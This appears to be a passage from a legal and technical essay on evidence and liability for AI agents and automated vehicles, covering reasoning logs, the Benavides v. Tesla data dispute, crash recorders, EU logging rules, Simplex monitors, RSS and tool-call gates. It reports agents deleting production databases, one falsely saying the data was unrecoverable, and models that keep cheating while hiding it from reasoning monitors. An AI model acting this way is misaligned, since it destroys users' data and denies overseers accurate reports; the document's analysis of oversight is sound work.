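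METR's setup may have helped the detector, because the models rarely used the clues until an unnatural prompt pushed them to. METR found that the results held up under modest attempts to make the models disguise their reasoning. But all three models are now old, and a court would want the test repeated on the model in dispute.

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. An agent that searches for a token, tests whether it works and then deletes a database probably has to plan in writing, so its reasoning is likely to contain evidence of the plan. But an agent can favor younger applicants without writing out any steps, so its reasoning may show no trace of the preference. Courts could therefore give written reasoning considerable weight as evidence of a plan, but very little as evidence that an agent was unbiased.

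### Explanations requested afterwards

Text written before an action can influence that action, unlike an explanation requested afterward. The model that writes the later explanation generally has no memory of its earlier calculations beyond the text it is given, so it produces a plausible account from the log and the question, much as another model could.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. They found that one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

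The PocketOS agent's "confession" is evidence of this weaker kind. Its stated assumption about the storage volume helps explain the deletion if the agent also wrote that assumption in its reasoning beforehand. Otherwise, the assumption may be a guess that fits the facts.

An agent's later account can also be wrong about simple facts. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production database and reported that he could not restore it, but he was able to.

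The American hearsay rule would not necessarily keep an AI agent's account of its own actions from a jury, because the rule covers statements by people and courts have generally treated machine output differently. Judges instead consider whether the process that produced the output is reliable. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed rule that would apply the standard for expert evidence to many machine outputs offered without an expert. A chatbot's apology would be unlikely to meet that standard, but a lawyer could still use it as a lead and check it against the log.

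### The missing data in Benavides

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent more than a year trying to get a record that Tesla already had. After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video showing what the car detected and planned. The plaintiffs requested crash data and such a video in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

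In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a hacker known as greentheonly found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. The car had marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion after the upload, as Teslas routinely did. Tesla had suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because an automatic update could have destroyed the evidence.

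The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate data it held, but was not persuaded that the failure was deliberate. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial. She still ordered Tesla to pay their legal and expert costs related to the snapshot and the video.

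The accounts of what happened to the snapshot are hard to reconcile. According to Bloom's order, it was on Tesla's servers all along, but Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that in October 2025 a state judge in a separate Florida case found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded orders to produce documents. That finding concerned other records and doesn't establish what happened to the snapshot.

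The recovered video showed the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, distances it would cover in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Smith told jurors that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The data established much of what the car had detected, but not how Tesla should have designed it to respond.

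Tesla later argued that the dispute had unfairly turned the jury against it. The jury heard three witnesses who testified only about the data. Bloom then ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it suggested Tesla knew its design was defective. Tesla has a point, because what a company does with data after a crash can't change how safe the car was. But jurors also had to decide how far to trust Tesla's account of its own software, and how the company handled the evidence seems relevant to that.

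The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they recovered the computers. Few victims could find an expert able to read them. Greentheonly says Tesla has since restricted access so much that the same recovery would now be impossible.

### What vehicles have to record

Nearly all new cars in the US carry an event data recorder, although federal rules don't require one. The rules do specify what a recorder must capture, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use shortly before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash recording period from 5 seconds to 20 and requires ten readings a second instead of two. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

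Standard crash recorders show what a car did, but little about why an automated car did it. In the Tempe crash, such a recorder could have shown the car's speed and the lack of braking, but not that the software kept changing how it classified Herzberg.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires a device called a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre, along with collisions and serious failures. Each entry has a time stamp and identifies the software version. These records should usually settle whether the human or the computer was driving. The regulation doesn't require the device to save the list of detected objects or the planned path, so the records often won't show which module failed.

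California's vehicle code goes further for fully automated vehicles. It requires a separate mechanism that saves the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must remain available for three years. Engineers could run this data through the original software to see how the car would have classified each object.

The NTSB (2026) found that no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot and BlueCruise to record data during a crash. Manufacturers therefore often lack the information to comply with a separate NHTSA order to report crashes involving these systems. The Board has asked for such a rule and for cars to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically.

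### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting every robot and autonomous system with an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record what the machine sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, including its decisions. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would have little reason to trust such machines.

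A box of this kind would have preserved the sequence of labels in Tempe independently of Uber's own development logs. Its record of a software agent would be less complete. The scaffold can save every prompt and tool call, but the closest it can get to recording the base model's internal state is saving the model's written reasoning, which may omit what mattered. Storing the network's internal activations as well would require an enormous amount of space, and experts can't yet interpret them reliably.

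Aviation also has independent investigators who know how to read the recorders and are entitled to the data. If a robot maker kept the recorder itself and decided who could see the data, victims would be in much the same position as the *Benavides* plaintiffs.

### Logging and disclosure in Europe

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. These duties were delayed and apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system's use.

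The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the log must help to identify risks and monitor operation, so a log without full inputs may comply.

Six months is also much shorter than the time a victim has to sue, which under the Product Liability Directive is generally three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company could lawfully delete the log long before the victim sues, unless the system's purpose called for keeping it longer or another law required it.

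Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including any log that still exists. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

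The claimant doesn't have to prove bad faith, a requirement that defeated the plaintiffs' request for severe sanctions in *Benavides*. If the directive had applied in that case and Tesla had never produced the snapshot, the court could have presumed a defect even if Tesla had only searched badly. Tesla could still have tried to rebut the presumption, and it might have avoided it by disclosing the snapshot late but before trial.

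The rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not apply to a company that never kept a log. A victim could argue that the company breached one of the AI Act's safety rules by not keeping a log, and that this breach triggers the presumption anyway. But a court might decide that a duty to keep records is too indirectly connected with the harm.

### Reasons to record less

Companies have some good reasons to limit what they keep or disclose. Prompts and source code can contain valuable secrets, and competitors could use a model's full reasoning to train their own. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model in 2024. Courts can usually protect such secrets without refusing access, as they did when Barr read Toyota's code in a secure room. The directive also requires judges to protect trade secrets during disclosure. The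 expense is harder to avoid, and IMDA's group thought that, together with delay and secrecy, it could make it impractical to establish the full facts.

Privacy is a harder objection, because the people in a log often have no part in the dispute. An accounting agent's inputs include other customers' bank details, and a robotaxi films everyone it passes. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order lasted until September. A better arrangement for agents would be to encrypt full inputs, delete most of them on schedule, and preserve the relevant ones automatically after an accident or complaint.

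Companies may also record less to avoid creating evidence against themselves. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve data generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it doesn't require the company to create records. If the company then carelessly loses electronic data, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm, but can't tell jurors to assume the data was unfavourable unless the company intended to deprive the other side of it.

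Suppose a manufacturer faces 100 claims of $100,000 each, and full logs would prove that its agent was at fault in 40 of them. With logs, it pays $4 million. Without them, perhaps only 10 claimants can prove their case, and it pays $1 million. If courts presumed a defect whenever the manufacturer had kept no log, and it could not rebut the presumption, it would pay all 100 claims, or $10 million, so keeping logs would save it $6 million.

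Judge Selna's ruling in the *St. John* case against Toyota had a similar but milder effect, because the lack of a recorded failure did not count in the company's favour. A full presumption should apply to whichever company controlled the logging, since it would be unfair to apply it to a small deployer whose supplier had decided what the agent logged.

If developers expect a model's written reasoning to be used in court, they may train the model to produce reasoning that looks innocent. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. Courts would do better to ask whether the developer preserved the reasoning and avoided rewarding or penalising it during training than to treat every suspicious sentence as an admission.

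## Whether to build a separate decision layer that can be audited

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence partly because nothing forces the agent to act on it. Engineers can instead add a separate decision layer that every consequential action must pass through. The layer records each action and can block it. Such layers differ in what they check, which affects what their records could prove.

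### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they can't fully trust. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safe controller can steady or stop the machine. A safety monitor checks the machine's state and selects which controller is in charge.

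The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the "region of attraction", the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to bring the machine back to balance. The monitor disconnects the network before the machine leaves that region and reconnects it when conditions are safe again. Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. For a small rover, whose surroundings were harder to describe in equations, they used a "safety envelope", which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles. They also isolated the monitor and the safe controller from the network's software, so that a fault or an attack there would not spread.

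*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority. The network may drive far better than the safe controller, but it keeps control only while the monitor allows it. Engineers therefore have to prove only that the monitor switches to the safe controller in time and that the safe controller works, not that the network is safe.

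### The safe following distance

In a vehicle, a decision layer can check the planner's proposed path before the controller carries it out. The layer needs rules precise enough for software to apply. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one such set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically. They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to human drivers, calls the original model a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions.

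RSS starts from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- **d**: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- **v_r** and **v_f**: the speeds of the rear and front cars
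- **t**: the rear car's response time
- **a**: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- **b_min**: the least braking that the rear car must apply afterwards
- **b_max**: the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as expected while the rear car is still accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

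Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 43.2 metres, or about 2.2 seconds of driving.

If the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". For half a second it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². If there is a collision, whichever car failed to respond properly is responsible.

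The rule also covers a car that swerves into the gap. Under RSS, the required response depends on whether the lengthwise or the sideways distance became unsafe last. Here it was the sideways distance, so the swerving car should have stopped moving sideways.

An expert with a reliable log of speeds, gaps and braking could work all this out without knowing anything about the planner's neural network. Researchers can also check the rule itself. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did this for the following distance with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and also produced code that tests simulated cars against the rule.

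### What the formula leaves open

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed values. Raising b_min from 4 m/s² to 6 cuts it from 43 metres to 24, so a car following at 30 metres would break the rule at the first value and obey it at the second. If the car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the safe distance would be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the values; otherwise, a manufacturer could set its own standard of care.

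RSS can also assign blame differently from a court. Read literally, it treats a front car that brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child as having responded improperly if the car behind then hits it, and few judges would agree. In another of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a crossing. A car with a green light may pass at normal speed and isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, but a jury might expect a driver to slow down if the pedestrian was a small child.

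The formula can't correct bad information from perception. Suppose the front car has slowed to 10 metres per second, but the perception module still reports 20. The decision layer will require a gap of 43 metres when the correct figure is 62. If the actual gap is 45 metres, the log will record the car as obeying the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem, which they would reduce by having at least two independent systems detect every object. An investigator would still need the sensor data to check whether the layer had received the right speed.

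### A gate on a software agent's tool calls

In a software agent, the natural place for a decision layer is between the base model's request for a tool and the tool itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate at this point as a fixed rule that reads the tool's name, the details of the request and the current state of the database, and allows or rejects the call. If the gate rejects the call, the tool never runs. The agent receives the reason and can try something else.

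The accounting agent could have a gate that rejects any payment over $1,000 to a bank account missing from the approved list. The gate would reject the forged invoice however persuasive its text was, because no language model applies the rule. *Agentao* (2026) describes a scaffold that can ask for confirmation as well as allow or reject an action, which would suit a genuine supplier that has changed banks. The scaffold also reports permission decisions to the application that hosts the agent.

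*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that nothing a model writes can cause a forbidden action if the gate that checks its actions is correctly implemented, contains no language model and covers every action. Covering every action is difficult. For example, a gate that checked only tools labelled as database tools might have missed the PocketOS deletion, because it went through the cloud provider's interface.

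The proof also covers only whether an action is permitted. An agent can still pay an approved supplier the wrong amount, and many judgements can't be reduced to a fixed rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes to cloud systems. It acknowledges that the gate can enforce an approval procedure, but that judgements about what a change means remain probabilistic.

Engineers also have to decide what happens if the gate crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the system records the error and lets the call through, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may be fine for a hotel booking but is a poor choice for deleting a database. If the log left out the crash, it would look as if the gate had approved the action.

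| Design | What it can record | What it can refuse | What its record may not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex monitor | The machine's state, the limit it approached, which controller was in charge | Further control by the network | Whether the measured state was correct |
| Path checker | Detected objects, proposed path, rule applied | A path that breaks a rule | Whether perception missed an object |
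| Permission gate | Requested action, its details, the decision and the reason | A tool call that breaks a rule | Whether an allowed action was sensible |

### What the makers of self-driving systems have chosen

A path checker needs the positions of other road users. A modular vehicle already produces a list of objects, but a pure end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving commands and may not produce such a list.

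Waymo combines the two approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that Waymo trains its main model end to end, so that it can use driving errors to improve every part of the model, but that the model also outputs objects and road features in a form that other software can use. A separate layer in the car verifies each path the model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable" and warns that people can't easily tell how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions.

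Tesla moved away from a modular design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the old approach was "so much easier to debug" but that human values were hard to turn into code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his example of judging whether animals beside the road intend to cross. He also said Tesla had built tools to make its network interpretable.

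Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, objects to combining rules with learning. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that hybrids can get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. He also thought it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's behaviour to one line of code. Nissan, one of Wayve's customers, is less comfortable with this. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions" (Shirouzu, July 2026).

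The companies' designs may be more alike than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI points out that end-to-end training is compatible with separate modules, and that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network does the main driving while conventional safety software runs in parallel to keep the car within set limits.

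Waymo and Wayve also have commercial reasons for their positions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its long head start in testing. Wayve sells software that it promises can move to new cities without maps or local rules.

Waymo's layer is also only partly independent of the main model. The company describes it as AI-based, although it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. The part of the main model that generates paths also generates signals for validating them. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, the layer may therefore fail too, unless it has other information about what is on the road.

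### Whether a car follows its stated reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models offer another way to make driving decisions easier to inspect. For each situation, Alpamayo 2 Super, released for commercial use in August 2026, can produce a path, a written explanation and a short label for the intended manoeuvre, such as "yield". According to NVIDIA, the explanation helps developers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. If it did this reliably, a court could learn much of what it wants to know from the explanation.

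Experiments on earlier models give reason for doubt. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, checked whether cars went in the direction their reasoning stated. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA, a model from another team, did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one driving dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

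Alpamayo's poor result may be partly due to the measurement, which judged the car's direction by the side where its path ended. A car that moves slightly left to pass a truck can still end up to the right if the road bends that way. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies how to detect such mismatches while a car is driving, similarly notes that the reasoning often describes a manoeuvre relative to the scene, while the path is just a series of points.

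Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the models' reasoning and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, even the most effective change moved the path less than a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning had more effect than changing its content. The direction AutoVLA stated usually matched its path, but this doesn't show that the words determined the path. As with the faithfulness tests on language models, a plausible explanation may be an unreliable account of the cause.

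Developers can train a model to act more consistently with its stated reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a method that did this for a driving model, but the model's predicted paths were about 5 per cent less accurate.

### What a decision layer costs

A separate decision layer for a software agent can require very little computation. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a company's written policy into fixed rules that gate the agent's actions, and compares this gate with a language model that reviews each action. Over 250 simulated tasks, the reviewing model required 347 calls, while the gate required none and took about three millionths of a second per decision.

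Preparing the rules was also inexpensive. A small model running on the company's own computers wrote ten rules, and the agent then completed 47.6 per cent of its attempts. For $1.02, a more powerful hosted model wrote 15 rules, one of which failed an automatic check. With the other 14, the agent completed 46.4 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, gates helped the agent complete more tasks, although one of the four accounted for most of the improvement.

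A separate decision layer is harder to build for machines that move. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can give its network only as much freedom as engineers can certify to be safe. If the region where they can prove the safe controller works is small, the monitor will often interrupt a network that was driving well. Nesti and colleagues add that switching between controllers can make a machine unstable and communication between the two systems causes delays.

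There is less evidence on whether a layer prevents crashes. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. But that figure covers the whole system, including its sensors and maps, so it doesn't show what the validation layer contributed. Comparing the same cars with and without the layer would be much more useful. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

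### The case for a layer

A well-designed layer would settle some disputes that are now expensive to resolve. If the gate logged its inputs, the log would show whether it had received the unfamiliar account number on the forged invoice. The log might also show repeated attempts because, as *NOMOS* notes, an agent can make a new plan after each refusal and try the attacker's account again. A deployer that ignored ten refused payments to the same account would find it hard to argue that the eleventh was unforeseeable.

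Testing fixed rules is also easier than proving safety from a driving record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 mph, a company would need at least 30 million miles to show that its car was as safe, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. It would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. A company can instead test a separate rule against thousands of prepared cases and keep it when replacing the network.

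A separate decision layer can also have a known owner. A base model's behaviour comes from its training data, its developer's methods and any changes a customer made later, whereas a rule that stops payments over $1,000 has an author, and a company can record who approved the threshold and when. If someone raised it to $100,000 the week before a forged invoice arrived, that record would show an investigator who approved the change.

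### Objections and replies

The layer depends on information from other parts of the agent, but engineers can reduce this weakness by giving it a second source. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, and explains that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail in the same way. Exact copies don't help much because a software fault can affect all of them. *GURU* describes this problem in the digital controls of nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. A gate for the accounting agent should likewise read the account number from the payment request and compare it with the company's supplier list, without relying on the model's summary of the invoice.

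Hand-written rules can also cause harm. Examples include Uber's one-second delay before braking and the 737 MAX software that pushed the plane's nose down based on one sensor's reading. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman because it followed a rule that normally makes roads safer. Wayve's head of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its designers did not predict.

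This objection is persuasive against a layer that takes over the driving, but less so against one that only refuses clearly dangerous actions. A payment can usually wait a few days, but a car at 70 mph has no equally safe way to do nothing, so its fallback needs as much testing as the network that drives it. People can at least inspect a written rule before it hurts anyone. For example, an engineer could have asked what Cruise's pull-over rule would do with a person under the car.

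A third problem is that the layer may record a decision that differs from what the agent does. If it logs "yield" while the car accelerates, the record is worse than no record. The layer should therefore check and record the actual path or tool call, and keep any written explanation separately. It could also reject a path that contradicts the stated manoeuvre, although the Alpamayo results suggest that such a rule might stop the car constantly unless the developer improved the model first.

 

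A company could build a cheap decision layer mainly to shield itself from liability. Suppose a system provider buys its decision layer from a subsidiary with $50,000 in assets and no insurance, and the layer wrongly approves payments that cost other businesses $2 million. If a statute made the layer's owner solely liable, the victims would recover 2.5 per cent of their losses. The subsidiary would also be liable under a rule that assigned responsibility to the component with the last chance to prevent the failure. The layer would then work like Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a small company would take the blame instead of a human operator.

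### Leaving liability with the whole system

Lawmakers can avoid this by leaving liability for the finished agent unchanged, whatever the layer records. The system provider would still have to pay any compensation it would have owed without the gate, and could then try to recover money from the subsidiary. That liability would give it a good reason to buy a better gate. The log would mainly help the companies divide the loss after the victim had been paid.

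For the same reason, a log that shows compliance should not end a victim's claim. The car that misread the speed of the vehicle ahead obeyed its rule by staying 45 metres back, but it was still too close. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that a company took care. They could treat a decision layer's approval in the same way, and give it less weight if the company chose the thresholds itself.

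Companies may object that they would pay for a layer that produces evidence against them and gives them no immunity. They would still benefit from fewer accidents, and a good record could help them defeat weak claims or recover money from suppliers. If courts also presumed a defect when a company had kept no adequate log, companies would be unlikely to avoid liability by leaving out the layer.

### Whether to require one by law

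If a law simply required an "independent decision layer", a company could comply without serving the law's purpose by adding a second neural network trained on the same data, or a gate with a single trivial rule. A law that prescribed one design in detail might exclude a safer one. Wayve's objection deserves some weight, since regulators don't yet have good evidence that hybrid driving systems are safer.

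Requiring particular functions would make more sense. For an agent that can pay money, delete data or dispense drugs, a legislature could require a check outside the base model before any action that is hard to reverse, and a record of the check's inputs and result. These agents have a limited number of dangerous actions, and ordinary software can often check the relevant facts. The requirement would be much harder to apply to an agent like Alice's, which can do almost anything through a web browser.

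For vehicles, regulators could start by requiring manufacturers to record which objects the car detected and which path it chose just before a crash. They could also set values for rules such as safe following distance, and test whether cars follow them by observing how they drive. A car with an end-to-end system could pass such a test without a separate decision layer, although its maker would have to produce a readable list of detected objects for the crash record.

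### Whether leaving it out is a defect

Courts may reach this question before legislators do. Under the risk-utility test, a claimant would argue that a decision layer was a reasonable alternative design and that leaving it out made the product unsafe.

The pill dispenser is a fairly easy case. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 dispensers and could add a gate that holds any dose above the drug's normal maximum. The gate would cost $100,000 in total, including pharmacists' time confirming unusual prescriptions. If it prevented three overdoses that cost $60,000 each, it would avoid $180,000 in losses, and the maker would struggle to justify leaving it out. But the gate has to check the final command, because a check on the model's output would miss a decimal point that the scaffold dropped later.

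As a business that lost only data and money, PocketOS would probably have to argue negligence instead, on the grounds that a careful company would have required a check before deletions.

In a vehicle case, the claimant could point to Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs as evidence that a separate safety layer is feasible, much as the *Benavides* plaintiffs could point to Cadillac's geofencing. The manufacturer would reply that the layer might brake for things that aren't there and that experts disagree about whether it makes cars safer, and a jury could reasonably agree with either side.

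The claimant would also have to prove causation. If the delivery van's perception module had detected the cyclist and the planned path still ran through her, a path checker would probably have rejected it. If the module had missed her and the checker relied on the same list of objects, the checker would have approved the path and she would have been hit anyway. If the manufacturer kept no record of the detected objects, both sides might be unable to show which had happened. As in the *St. John* case, the missing record should not count in the manufacturer's favour.
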